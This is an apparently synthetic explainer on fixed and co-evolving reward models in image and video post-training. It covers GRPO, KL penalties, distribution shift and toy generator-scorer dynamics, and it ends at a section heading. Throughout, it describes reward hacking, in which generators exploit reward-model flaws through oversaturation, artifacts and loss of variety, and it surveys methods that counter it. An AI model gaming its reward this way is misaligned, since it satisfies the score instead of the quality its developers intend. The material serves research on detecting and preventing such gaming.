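# Reward Models That Change With the Generator: Co-Evolving and Fixed Rewards in Multimodal Post-Training

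## What does it mean for a reward model to be fixed, or to change with the policy?

A reward model is a neural network that gives an output, such as an image or a written answer, a score meant to represent its quality. Developers use reward models in the post-training of image generators, video generators and multimodal language models (language models that also take in images). Pretraining on a large dataset teaches a generator to produce images like those in the dataset. Post-training then adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher, on the assumption that people will prefer higher-scoring outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, so for images and video the policy is the generator.

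Most of this work uses a fixed reward model. Developers train it beforehand, and its weights stay the same while the policy learns from its scores. A co-evolving reward model keeps learning from the policy's recent outputs during the policy's training. The choice matters because training changes what the policy produces. A fixed reward model is trained on images from an earlier generator, and after enough policy updates it has to score images unlike any of them, a problem known as distribution shift. A co-evolving reward model can adapt to these new outputs, but it may score the same image differently early and late in training.

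### From noise to an image

Most current image generators start from random noise and repeatedly apply a network that removes some of it, with the text prompt as a further input. To train this network, called a diffusion model, developers gradually add noise to real images, and the network learns to predict a slightly cleaner version at each noise level.

Flow matching is a close relative of diffusion that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe as the dominant choice in recent image and video models. It draws a straight line between an image x₀ and a noise sample x₁:

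xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, with t running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise).

The network receives the mixture xₜ and learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀, the direction from image to noise. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, its value halfway between them is 0.2 and its velocity is −1.2. Generation goes in the opposite direction, from noise to image, so ten equal steps each add 0.12 and bring the pixel from −0.4 to 0.8. Many generators work on latents, compressed representations of an image, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels.

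Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more probable, which requires calculating how probable each output was. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a finished diffusion image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gets around this by treating each denoising step as an action. The state is the prompt, the timestep and the current noisy image. The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only after the last step. Each step is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean the network predicts, so its probability is easy to calculate, and training can raise the probability of the steps that led to a good image.

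Flow matching lacks the random draw, since the same starting noise always leads to the same image. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the deterministic sampler with a random one that keeps the same distribution of images at every noise level. They also cut the number of steps during training from 40 to 10, because rough images were good enough to learn from.

### Scores from pairwise preferences

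Reward models usually learn from people's choices between outputs. For example, a person might see two images generated from the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" and prefer image A to image B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

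P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If A is the preferred response and the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability that A wins is 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, and the next update would push the scores harder towards the right order. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, because only the difference matters, much as in chess ratings. The absolute level of a reward therefore has no meaning, which makes it hard to compare scores from two versions of a reward model.

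*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early reward model of this kind for images. Trained annotators ranked four to nine images for each prompt, which gave 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. The model picked the preferred image in about 65% of test pairs, while the researchers agreed with one another about 71% of the time. So a reward model only roughly estimates human preferences, even on the kind of image it learned from.

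### GRPO and the KL penalty

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, began as a method for language models and is now common for images. The policy makes a group of G outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and each output receives an advantage:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the policy makes four pictures of the bicycle that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the denoising steps behind the last two pictures more probable and those behind the first two less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. Real groups are often larger. For example, *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used sixteen images per prompt.

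If the reward model added 0.3 to all four pictures' scores, the advantages would not change. A change in the reward model redirects GRPO only when it changes the scores within a group relative to one another. GRPO needs only a score from the reward model, not a gradient. Some other methods, including the one Xu and colleagues built on ImageReward, pass the score's gradient back into the generator.

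Most of these systems add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before post-training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalised reward for an output y to an input x as

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ),

where π is the policy, ρ the original model and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become four times as likely as the original model to give a certain output, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, and a score of 0.80 shrinks to 0.66. For flow-matching models the penalty has a simple form. At each step it is proportional to the squared difference between the velocity that the policy predicts and the velocity that the original model predicts.

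One reason Ziegler and colleagues gave for the KL penalty bears directly on fixed rewards. The penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data, where the reward model is valid. Co-evolution addresses the same problem by updating the reward model's training data to follow the policy.

### Four degrees of coupling

The bicycle prompt can show how closely a reward model may be tied to the policy. Suppose the reward model overrates strong colour, a bias that Mao and colleagues report for several widely used preference models, and the picture that scored 0.8 is the one with the most glaring red.

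A **frozen** reward model scores any given picture the same way throughout the policy's training, so its bias towards strong colour persists. The policy learns that glaring red raises its score, and after some hundreds of updates nearly every bicycle it generates is glaring red. The policy has gained reward without gaining the quality that the reward is meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement the common two-stage recipe, in which developers train the reward model on human preferences and then optimise the generator against it.

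A reward model can be refreshed between rounds of policy training. The developers stop training, show people the new bicycles and collect fresh comparisons, in which people prefer the plainer ones. They train a new reward model on these choices, then freeze it for a second round of policy training. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a technical report on a Chinese-English image generator, describes such a cycle, in which people annotate the improved generator's outputs and a "bad-case-aware" reward model is trained on the results. According to the report, this gives more stability and control than updating the reward models dynamically, though it presents this as development experience, not a measured comparison.

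**The reward model can be a separate network, updated in alternation with the policy.** It changes while the policy is still training, and nobody has to look at the policy's new pictures. Mao and colleagues supplied eight reference pictures for each prompt, made by another image generator, and trained the reward model to score them above the policy's pictures. With rewards based on human preference, retraining starts when the policy's average score overtakes the references' average. If the references show bicycles in ordinary paint, the glaring bicycle's score can drop from 0.8 to 0.3 within a single run. If the other three pictures keep their scores, the group's mean falls to 0.375, and the glaring picture's advantage turns from positive to negative.

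With **shared weights**, one network generates the outputs and scores them. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that writes several answers to a question, then receives them all in a single prompt and writes a score for each. A unified multimodal model, which both understands and generates images, could do the same with pictures. It would generate four images of a bicycle, take them back as input and rate them. An update that makes glaring red more likely in its images also changes the weights that produce the ratings, and may shift those ratings in a direction nobody chose. *URPO* mixes two other kinds of data into its training batches: answers ranked by people or other AI systems, and reasoning problems with checkable solutions. These act as an anchor, meaning a source of supervision that the policy cannot alter.

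Refreshing and alternating differ in timing and in the supervision they can use. People have time to label new images before a reward model is refreshed, but not when it changes every few steps. An alternating reward model therefore depends on supervision that already exists, such as reference pictures. Su and colleagues argue that repeated relabelling is too slow for their setting, because their video generator's outputs moved outside the range the reward model was trained on within a few hundred updates.

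CoRe's reward model falls between a separate network and one that fully shares the generator's weights. It consists of a small scoring head on top of the video generator's internal features. The head trains for ten steps while the generator is held fixed, and then the generator trains for one. That generator step also changes the features the head uses, so the score of the same video can change because of updates to either the head or the generator.

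### Reward models and critics

Some reinforcement-learning methods also train a critic, or value function, which is a network that predicts how much reward the policy will eventually receive from its current state. Like a co-evolving reward model, a critic changes throughout training and outputs a single number, so the two are easy to confuse. For image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) defines the critic as the expected final reward given a noisy latent, the time and the prompt.

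A critic has to change as the policy improves, even if the reward model stays frozen. For example, a policy could complete a noisy, half-finished picture of a bicycle in many ways. If the completed pictures score 0.5 on average, the critic's correct value for the half-finished picture is 0.5. If more training raises that average to 0.7, the correct value rises to 0.7 as well. A frozen reward model would still give any particular finished picture the same score as before, so the average rises only because the policy completes the picture better.

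A critic and a reward model can have similar designs. Liang and colleagues initialize their critic from the pretrained diffusion model and train it on noisy latents. The reward model in CoRe also uses the generator's features and reads noisy latents, which makes it a latent reward model, one that scores the compressed representation without decoding it. The two networks differ in their training targets. The critic learns to match the final rewards from a separate reward function, while the reward model in CoRe learns from preferred videos, less-preferred videos and the generator's own samples, and so defines the reward itself. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it compares each output's score with the group's average.

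### How the reward came to be frozen

Training the scorer and the generator together is the older idea. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) paired a generator with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data rather than the generator. Training alternated between the two networks, with the discriminator learning to tell real samples from generated ones and the generator learning to make that harder. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse, turning many different noise inputs into the same output. Their discriminator measured resemblance to the training data, not human preference.

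Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward predictor that learned from human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. The predictor kept learning from new comparisons as the policy improved. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the policy did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. They attributed this to the policy's changing behaviour, which kept leading it into situations that the early comparisons did not cover, so the predictor had captured only part of the true reward. Human error is unlikely to explain the result, since in these tests a program generated the comparisons from the game's real score.

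Two years later the evidence was more mixed. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts, retraining the reward model 19 times during training. Human labellers preferred its summaries 71% of the time over those of a policy whose reward model had learned only from the original model's outputs. The two approaches performed about equally on two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful style and in a vividly descriptive one. Retraining also delayed policy training, which had to pause whenever the human labels fell behind schedule. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) switched to batches, in which it collected comparisons, fitted a reward model, optimised the policy, and repeated the process if needed.

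Most work on images trained the reward model on one batch of data and did not update it as the generator changed. Xu and colleagues finished training ImageReward before tuning a diffusion model against it. Black and colleagues used, among other rewards, an existing predictor of aesthetic quality trained on 176,000 human ratings. They mention one precedent that differs, a 2023 method by Fan and Lee that trained a diffusion model with a discriminator as its only reward, though its aim was to match the training data more closely. *Flow-GRPO* followed in 2025, with the preference model PickScore as one of its fixed rewards. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in the line of research it started. One method in that line, published by Mao and colleagues in November 2025, keeps GRPO for the generator but takes its reward from a discriminator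 trained in alternation with it, much as in the original 2014 GAN.

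## How does training against a fixed reward model work, and where does it fail?

With a fixed reward model, developers set the policy's target before training it. The target is a distribution of images that can be derived with a short calculation. Many failures of fixed rewards occur because this distribution favours images that the reward model overrates.

### The target set by a frozen reward

Take a single prompt. Let p(x) be the probability that the policy generates image x, and p_base(x) the probability that the original model does. Dividing the penalised reward from the previous section by β, and averaging it over the policy's images, gives the objective to maximise:

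J(p) = E[λ r(x)] − KL(p ‖ p_base), with λ = 1/β.

Here E is the average over the policy's images, and the KL divergence is the average of log(p(x) / p_base(x)) over the same images. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Because λ r(x) is the logarithm of exp(λ r(x)), the two terms merge:

J(p) = E[log( p_base(x) exp(λ r(x)) / p(x) )].

The numerator does not sum to one over all images, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

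p*(x) = p_base(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

Substituting p* into the objective gives J(p) = log Z − KL(p ‖ p*). Z does not depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when p = p*. The optimal policy is therefore the original model with each image's probability reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) both start from this result. If the reward and the original model are frozen, p* stays the same throughout training.

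Suppose the original model makes four kinds of bicycle picture equally often, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with the glaring red ones at 0.8. The target distribution then depends on λ:

| λ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 (glaring red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 12% | 19% | 28% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.5% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

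The same exponential also magnifies errors in the reward. If people would score the glaring pictures at 0.3, a correct reward model with λ = 10 would give them about 4% of the target. Overrating them by 0.5 raises their share to 86.5%. The table also shows that the target itself can be less varied, so even a perfect optimiser can lose variety.

The original model also limits the target. He et al. point out that two images with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the original model, so a good image that the original model almost never makes will stay rare.

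Real training only approximates this optimum. Runs stop early, and GRPO divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which changes the reward's weight for each prompt. Some methods leave out the KL penalty, which corresponds to an infinite λ, where only the highest-scoring images remain in the target.

### Ways of reaching the target

Policy-gradient methods need only the reward model's scores. An early example is DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPOK, by Fan, Watkins and colleagues, added a KL penalty. Flow-GRPO applies GRPO to image generators, and DanceGRPO applies it to both image and video generators. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%, and text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 92%. These measures were also the training rewards, so the gains show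 how well the method optimises a reward, but not whether the images improved in other ways. Unlike Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO starts all the samples for a prompt from the same noise and has no KL penalty in the version that Ye and colleagues tested.

Both methods give every denoising step the same advantage, based on the finished image. Early steps settle the layout and late steps the details, so a shared advantage gives the policy little information about which steps helped. DenseGRPO, a later method, gets more information from the same frozen reward model by predicting the clean image at each step and measuring how much its score changes. According to the survey, this raised the PickScore result from 22.5 to 23.1.

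ReFL, which Xu and colleagues introduced with ImageReward, passes gradients back through the reward model, as does a similar method called DRaFT. Because the reward model is differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction to change each pixel, and then each weight of the generator, to increase the score. These gradients carry much more information than a single score, so training can take far fewer steps.

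Diffusion-DPO, by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, has no explicit reward model. The formula for the optimum explains how this is possible. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x) = β log( p*(x) / p_base(x) ) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. The probability that a person prefers image A to image B then depends on how much more or less likely the policy is than the original model to generate each image. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to human choices, with no reward network to freeze. In the standard version, however, the preference pairs are still fixed, so they become outdated as the policy changes.

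### What freezing buys

A frozen reward model gives the same image the same score throughout training, so a rise in the average reward must come from the policy. Researchers can also compare runs that use different algorithms or learning rates by scoring a batch of images from each. Freezing also simplifies the engineering. Ye and colleagues put their reward models on a separate server with 512 GPUs, which scored videos while training continued. Because the reward models' weights never changed, the server did not need updates from the training run.

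Developers can also test a reward model before using it. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters on 2,500 human preference pairs resembling the training data and on more than 4,000 unfamiliar pairs from public datasets. Accuracy on the unfamiliar pairs better predicted how useful a reward model would be. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 2-billion one on familiar pairs (65.4% against 69.4%) but better on unfamiliar ones (71.9% against 69.6%). The image generator Seedream 3.0 followed its prompts better when trained with the 4-billion model, scoring 79.5 in human evaluation, against 75.3 with the 2-billion model.

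No such test can include images that the policy has not yet learned to make.

### High scores for broken images

He and colleagues call a reward hackable if some policy that maximises it does worse than the original model on the true reward. Nobody can calculate the true reward for images, so researchers rely on human votes and held-out measures.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards for training Janus-Pro, a unified multimodal model that generates an image as a sequence of tokens instead of by denoising. Training ran for about 3,000 steps. The first reward, HPS, predicts human preference. The second, Grounding DINO, is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, is a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combines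 HPS with the detector.

Training with HPS raised aesthetic scores, but the images had oversaturated colours and matched their prompts less well. Metrics in HPS training began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training with the detector and ORM led to simple scenes centred on a few objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All four rewards led to structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues had earlier suspected that passing gradients back through the reward makes hacking more likely, but these results show that reinforcement learning is also vulnerable to it.

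Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with artifacts, to test whether reward models could detect the artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance, and an aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave equal scores in 143 pairs, which makes sense because a bent racket is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward was the best of the existing models at 68%, with ties counted as half. Most of these rewards would penalise a policy little or not at all for generating images with artifacts.

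This also explains why combining rewards has limited effect. HPS and the detector together gave steadier improvements than either alone, but the artifacts and oversaturation remained because an average of rewards cannot penalise a fault that none of them detects.

GPT-4o's ratings on a separate benchmark, WISE, show less harm to realism. For the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, all four rewards raised realism above the original model's 0.355, and the combination reached 0.481. For the 7-billion-parameter version, which started at 0.547, HPS alone lowered realism to 0.475 and the detector alone lowered it to 0.517, while the combination raised it to 0.570.

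Hong and colleagues then added a reward for the missing quality. This reward, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "no" when prompted with a question about whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They automatically refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the test pairs, though unlike the other models it had been tuned for this task. Adding it to the HPS and detector combination raised the larger model's realism from 0.570 to 0.647 but lowered its aesthetic rating from 0.676 to 0.588.

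### Preference mode collapse

A generator can converge on a narrow range of high-scoring images, so an image may look good by itself but be nearly identical to the generator's other images. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*.

They built a benchmark, DivGenBench, with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and tones. Its face measure is the average similarity between face-recognition embeddings, so lower is better. Style coverage compares the range of generated styles with that of real paintings. Layout variety measures how differently objects are placed in images from the same prompt, and tonal variety is the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast. Chen and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev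 using HPS-v2.1, a version of HPS, as the reward:

| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

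Flow-GRPO had the highest reward and the least variety on all four measures. When 20 people chose which model best delivered the requested variety of tones, they picked the original FLUX 26.7% of the time and Flow-GRPO 7.7%.

D²-Align, the method in the last row, corrects the reward before the policy trains on it. HPS-v2.1 turns the image and the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers representing their content, and scores the image by how similar the two are. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy image, closer to what a person would give. Instead of searching for more such words, they learned a vector b that shifts the prompt's embedding e. They compute e₊ from e + b and e₋ from e − b, rescale both to length one, and score images against

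ẽ = e₋ + 1.5 (e₊ − e₋).

Training updates b for 3,000 steps with the generator frozen, then freezes b and updates the generator for 20 steps. The loss for b has no term for bias or diversity, so only experiments support the claim that b corrects a bias.

The comparison is uneven because DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO trained the generator for 300 steps, more than D²-Align did. Shorter training would keep its generator closer to the original model, but it would not explain why D²-Align scored higher than the original on all four diversity measures. In a separate blind test of five models, evaluators chose D²-Align's images as the best overall 48.2% of the time.

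### When the scores bunch together

As a policy converges, the images in a group become more alike, and the reward model has smaller differences to score. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of scores within a group fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning with HPSv3, a reward model trained mostly on images from older generators. The paper attributes the fall to distribution shift, which Su and colleagues also found with a frozen latent reward model for video. Some of the fall is to be expected even from a perfect reward model, because more similar images deserve more similar scores.

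Low spread in the scores is a particular problem for GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation. In the bicycle example, scores 0.2 apart gave advantages from −1.34 to 1.34. Four nearly identical pictures with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would get the same four advantages. If those small differences are only noise in the reward model, GRPO gives the noise as much weight as it would give real differences in quality.

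He et al. tested removing the division as a fix. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text and used HPSv3 as a held-out measure. The original model scored 9.70. After ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty, it scored 8.11, and without the division it scored 8.32. The change helped slightly, but the model still scored well below its starting point.

### The KL penalty's blind spot

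A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model can score reliably. Ye and colleagues found that the penalty can fail even when the measured divergence stays under control. They trained Cosmos2.5, a video generator, with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 256 iterations. The rewards rose, but people preferred the original model's videos. In one Flow-GRPO run with a strong penalty (β = 0.1), the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, yet unrealistic noise textures appeared later.

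Their explanation is that the penalty compares the policy with the original model on the policy's own half-finished videos. As training moves these videos away from anything in the original model's training data, this reference model's predictions become unreliable, as the reward model's do under the same distribution shift. Small differences at each denoising step can also accumulate into a large change in the finished video.

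Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning, or DDRL, instead tests the policy on data it did not generate. At each training iteration, the policy generates a group of videos and receives advantages as in GRPO. The method also adds noise to a video from a dataset and measures how well the policy predicts that noise, as in pretraining. The policy has to improve its reward while still denoising the dataset's videos well. Ye and colleagues prove that an idealised version has the optimum p_data(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z. This is the same target as before, with the data distribution in place of the original model. The practical algorithm omits a reward transformation used in the proof, so the guarantee does not strictly cover it.

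The main comparison used a shorter training run of 128 iterations to limit hacking in the other methods. The reward, VideoAlign, averaged scores for text alignment, motion and visual quality. On text-to-video generation with the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model, DDRL raised the reward from 0.408 to 0.604, while DanceGRPO raised it to 0.715. Voters nevertheless preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 percentage points, and to the original model's by 22.9 points. DDRL improved all three component scores, whereas DanceGRPO improved motion and visual quality but lowered text alignment from 1.69 to 1.50. Another limit on ensembles is therefore that an average of several rewards can rise while one of them falls.

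Voters preferred DDRL to every alternative in all eight video settings, though by smaller margins with the 14-billion-parameter model. The voting was double-blind, but about half of the 15 voters had co-written the paper. DDRL also worked when the anchor was synthetic data, in this case images from the original model. In a text-rendering test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached an accuracy of 0.823, close to Flow-GRPO's 0.845, and voters preferred its images by 22.1 points.

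### Penalising only the doubtful images

GARDO (He et al.) applies the usual KL penalty selectively, on the reasoning that the penalty helps only where the reward is wrong and slows learning elsewhere. It targets images that the training reward rates much higher than other reward models do. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward, minus the average share it beats on two auxiliary models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. For example, if the training reward is text accuracy, an image that beats 95% of the batch on that reward but only 30% and 40% on the auxiliary models has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Only the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch, receive the KL penalty.

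GARDO also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy whenever the two have diverged far enough, or after a set number of steps. Finally, it multiplies positive advantages by a measure of how different an image is from its nearest neighbour in the group, so training most strongly reinforces images that are both good and unusual.

The results below come from training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on text rendering and 2,000 steps on GenEval. Training did not use HPSv3.

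| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 after text training | GenEval | HPSv3 after GenEval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 0.95 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

On text rendering, GARDO nearly matched the unpenalised run without any loss on HPSv3. On GenEval, it matched the unpenalised score and avoided most of the loss in quality, but still ended below the original model on HPSv3. The ordinary penalty protected quality better but made progress much slower, though the run with that penalty also left out the division by the standard deviation. GARDO's policy also generalised a little better. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, it drew exactly ten objects 38% of the time, compared with 28% for unpenalised GRPO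 and 1% for the original model.

Each time the reference is reset to the current policy, the original constraint weakens, so the target moves even though the reward model is frozen. Suppose training with a full KL penalty reaches p_base(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z, and this policy becomes the new reference. Further training multiplies it by exp(λ r(x)) again, so the next optimum is proportional to p_base(x) exp(2λ r(x)). In the bicycle example, one reset moves the target from the row for λ = 10 to the row for λ = 20, and the share of glaring red pictures grows from 86.5% to 98.2%. With repeated resets, GARDO depends more heavily on its auxiliary models to catch the images that the reward overrates.

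### Larger reward models

A more accurate reward model should have fewer errors to exploit. RewardDance tests this by increasing the reward model's size. In its main version, a vision-language model compares two images made from the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether one is better than the other. The reward model stays frozen while the generator trains on gradients passed back through it.

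Wu and colleagues asked human evaluators whether images contained what their prompts described. Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 before reinforcement learning, 74.9 after training with a 1-billion-parameter reward model and 84.8 with a 26-billion-parameter one. FLUX.1-dev gained less from the larger reward model, scoring 67.0 before training, 70.7 with the smaller model and 73.6 with the larger. On text-to-video prompts, evaluators' net preference for the trained model over the untrained one grew from 28% to 49%.

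These are substantial gains in following the prompt, but the evidence about reward hacking is weaker. Wu et al. found that rewards kept varying late in training with the 26-billion-parameter reward model but hardly varied with the smallest ones, which they interpret as a sign that the larger model is more resistant to hacking. However, this variation is in the scores of the same reward models that the policy is optimising, and different reward models may spread their scores differently over the same images. A held-out measure of realism or diversity would be a stronger test. He et al. also object that a larger reward model remains vulnerable to images outside its training distribution.

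### Adjusting the score to the stage of training

HPSv3++ is a reward model designed to handle distribution shift. Its first training stage updates HPSv3 with about 191,000 human preference pairs on images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. The second stage adds two inputs: an estimate of the generator's capability, which the model infers from the images, and a number for how far reinforcement learning has progressed. This stage uses human preferences and unlabelled images from several generators, including checkpoints saved during earlier reinforcement-learning runs. One loss term favours a larger spread of scores within a group, particularly for stronger generators and later in reinforcement learning.

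The spread increased from 1.23 to 2.67 during reinforcement learning, but the model was trained to increase it, so this is not independent evidence of better judgement. GRPO would benefit only if the ranking or the relative distances between the scores improved. If every difference within a group grew by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the change.

With Qwen-Image, 12 annotators compared images for 100 prompts and preferred the policy trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons. With FLUX.1-dev, 500 steps of training with HPSv3 lowered the GenEval score from 0.870 to 0.825, while training with HPSv3++ raised it to 0.903. But FLUX.1-dev's CLIPScore, a measure of how well images match their prompts, fell further with HPSv3++ (from 0.271 to 0.246) than with HPSv3 (to 0.263). With SDXL, an older generator, GenEval scores fell under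 both reward models, though less under HPSv3++. Both reward models were also more prone to hacking under aggressive training settings, and the visible difference between them was small under conservative ones.

HPSv3++ has fixed weights, but the same image can receive different scores early and late in training, so a comparison between two checkpoints has to hold the stage input constant. In *HPSv3++*, changing only that input on a fixed set of SDXL images increased the spread of scores from 1.24 to 1.60. The adjustment follows a pattern learned from earlier runs, and the reward model does not learn from the run it is scoring.

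## Why do the dynamics change when the reward moves?

A frozen reward model gives training a fixed target, the distribution p* from the previous section, and each good update moves the policy closer to it. When the reward model also learns during training, the target moves. The policy's outputs change the reward model, and the new scores change the policy, so the optimisation becomes a two-player game. Such a game can converge, cycle or diverge, depending on details that matter little when only one network learns. All three outcomes can occur even when the generator and the reward model have only one parameter each.

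### One number for the generator, one for the scorer

Suppose a bicycle picture has only one property, x, which measures how strong its red is compared with real photographs. The average x is 0 for photographs and θ for the generator's pictures. The reward model scores a picture as wx, so it favours strong colour when w is positive and dull colour when w is negative. The generator's average score is wθ, which has slope w with respect to θ, so gradient training with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1w to θ at each step, or θ′ = w for short. All the runs below start with θ = 0, so the generator already matches the photographs, and w = 1, so the reward model has an unjustified bias towards strong colour.

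If w is frozen at 1, θ rises by 0.1 a step, reaches 10 after 100 steps and keeps growing. A KL penalty stops this growth. For normal distributions with variance one, the KL divergence between a generator with mean θ and an original model with mean 0 is θ²/2, so a penalty of weight β adds −βθ to the gradient. The total gradient, w − βθ, is zero at θ = w/β, where the generator stops changing. With w = 1 and β = 0.5, this is θ = 2. The formula for p* gives the same answer, because multiplying a normal distribution of variance one by exp(wx/β) moves its mean by w/β.

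Now let the reward model be a discriminator that learns to score photographs above generated pictures. The gap between their average scores is w·0 − wθ = −wθ, and its slope with respect to w is −θ, so w′ = −θ. If both networks update at the same time, each step is

θ_new = θ + 0.1w, w_new = w − 0.1θ.

At first the positive w makes the pictures redder. Strong colour then becomes a sign of a generated picture, so w falls. It reaches zero after about 16 steps, but by then θ is 1.08. Then w turns negative and the colour weakens. By step 32, θ is back near 0, but w is −1.17, so the generator passes the photographs' level of colour and starts making dull pictures. A full cycle takes about 63 steps.

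The circle also widens. Squaring and adding the two updates gives

θ_new² + w_new² = 1.01 (θ² + w²),

because the cross terms cancel. The distance from the resting point (0, 0) therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, or about 1.64-fold in 100 steps.

A term that shrinks w, giving w′ = −θ − γw, acts like friction. With γ = 1, θ and w spiral inwards. Colour peaks at 0.58 and then returns to the photographs' level.

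A scorer could also learn in the opposite direction, giving higher scores to whatever the policy already produces. Then w′ = +θ. Redder pictures raise the reward for red, which makes the pictures redder still. The sum θ + w grows by 10% a step, and neither number is bounded.

| Scorer | Scorer's rule | θ after 100 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | w = 1 | 10 | Grows steadily |
| Frozen, KL pull with β = 0.5 | w = 1 | 1.99 | Stops at 2 |
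| Discriminator | w′ = −θ | −0.85 | Circles outwards |
| Damped discriminator | w′ = −θ − w | 0.003 | Spirals in to 0 |
| Scorer that agrees with the policy | w′ = +θ | about 6,890 | Runs away |

### Why a discriminator circles

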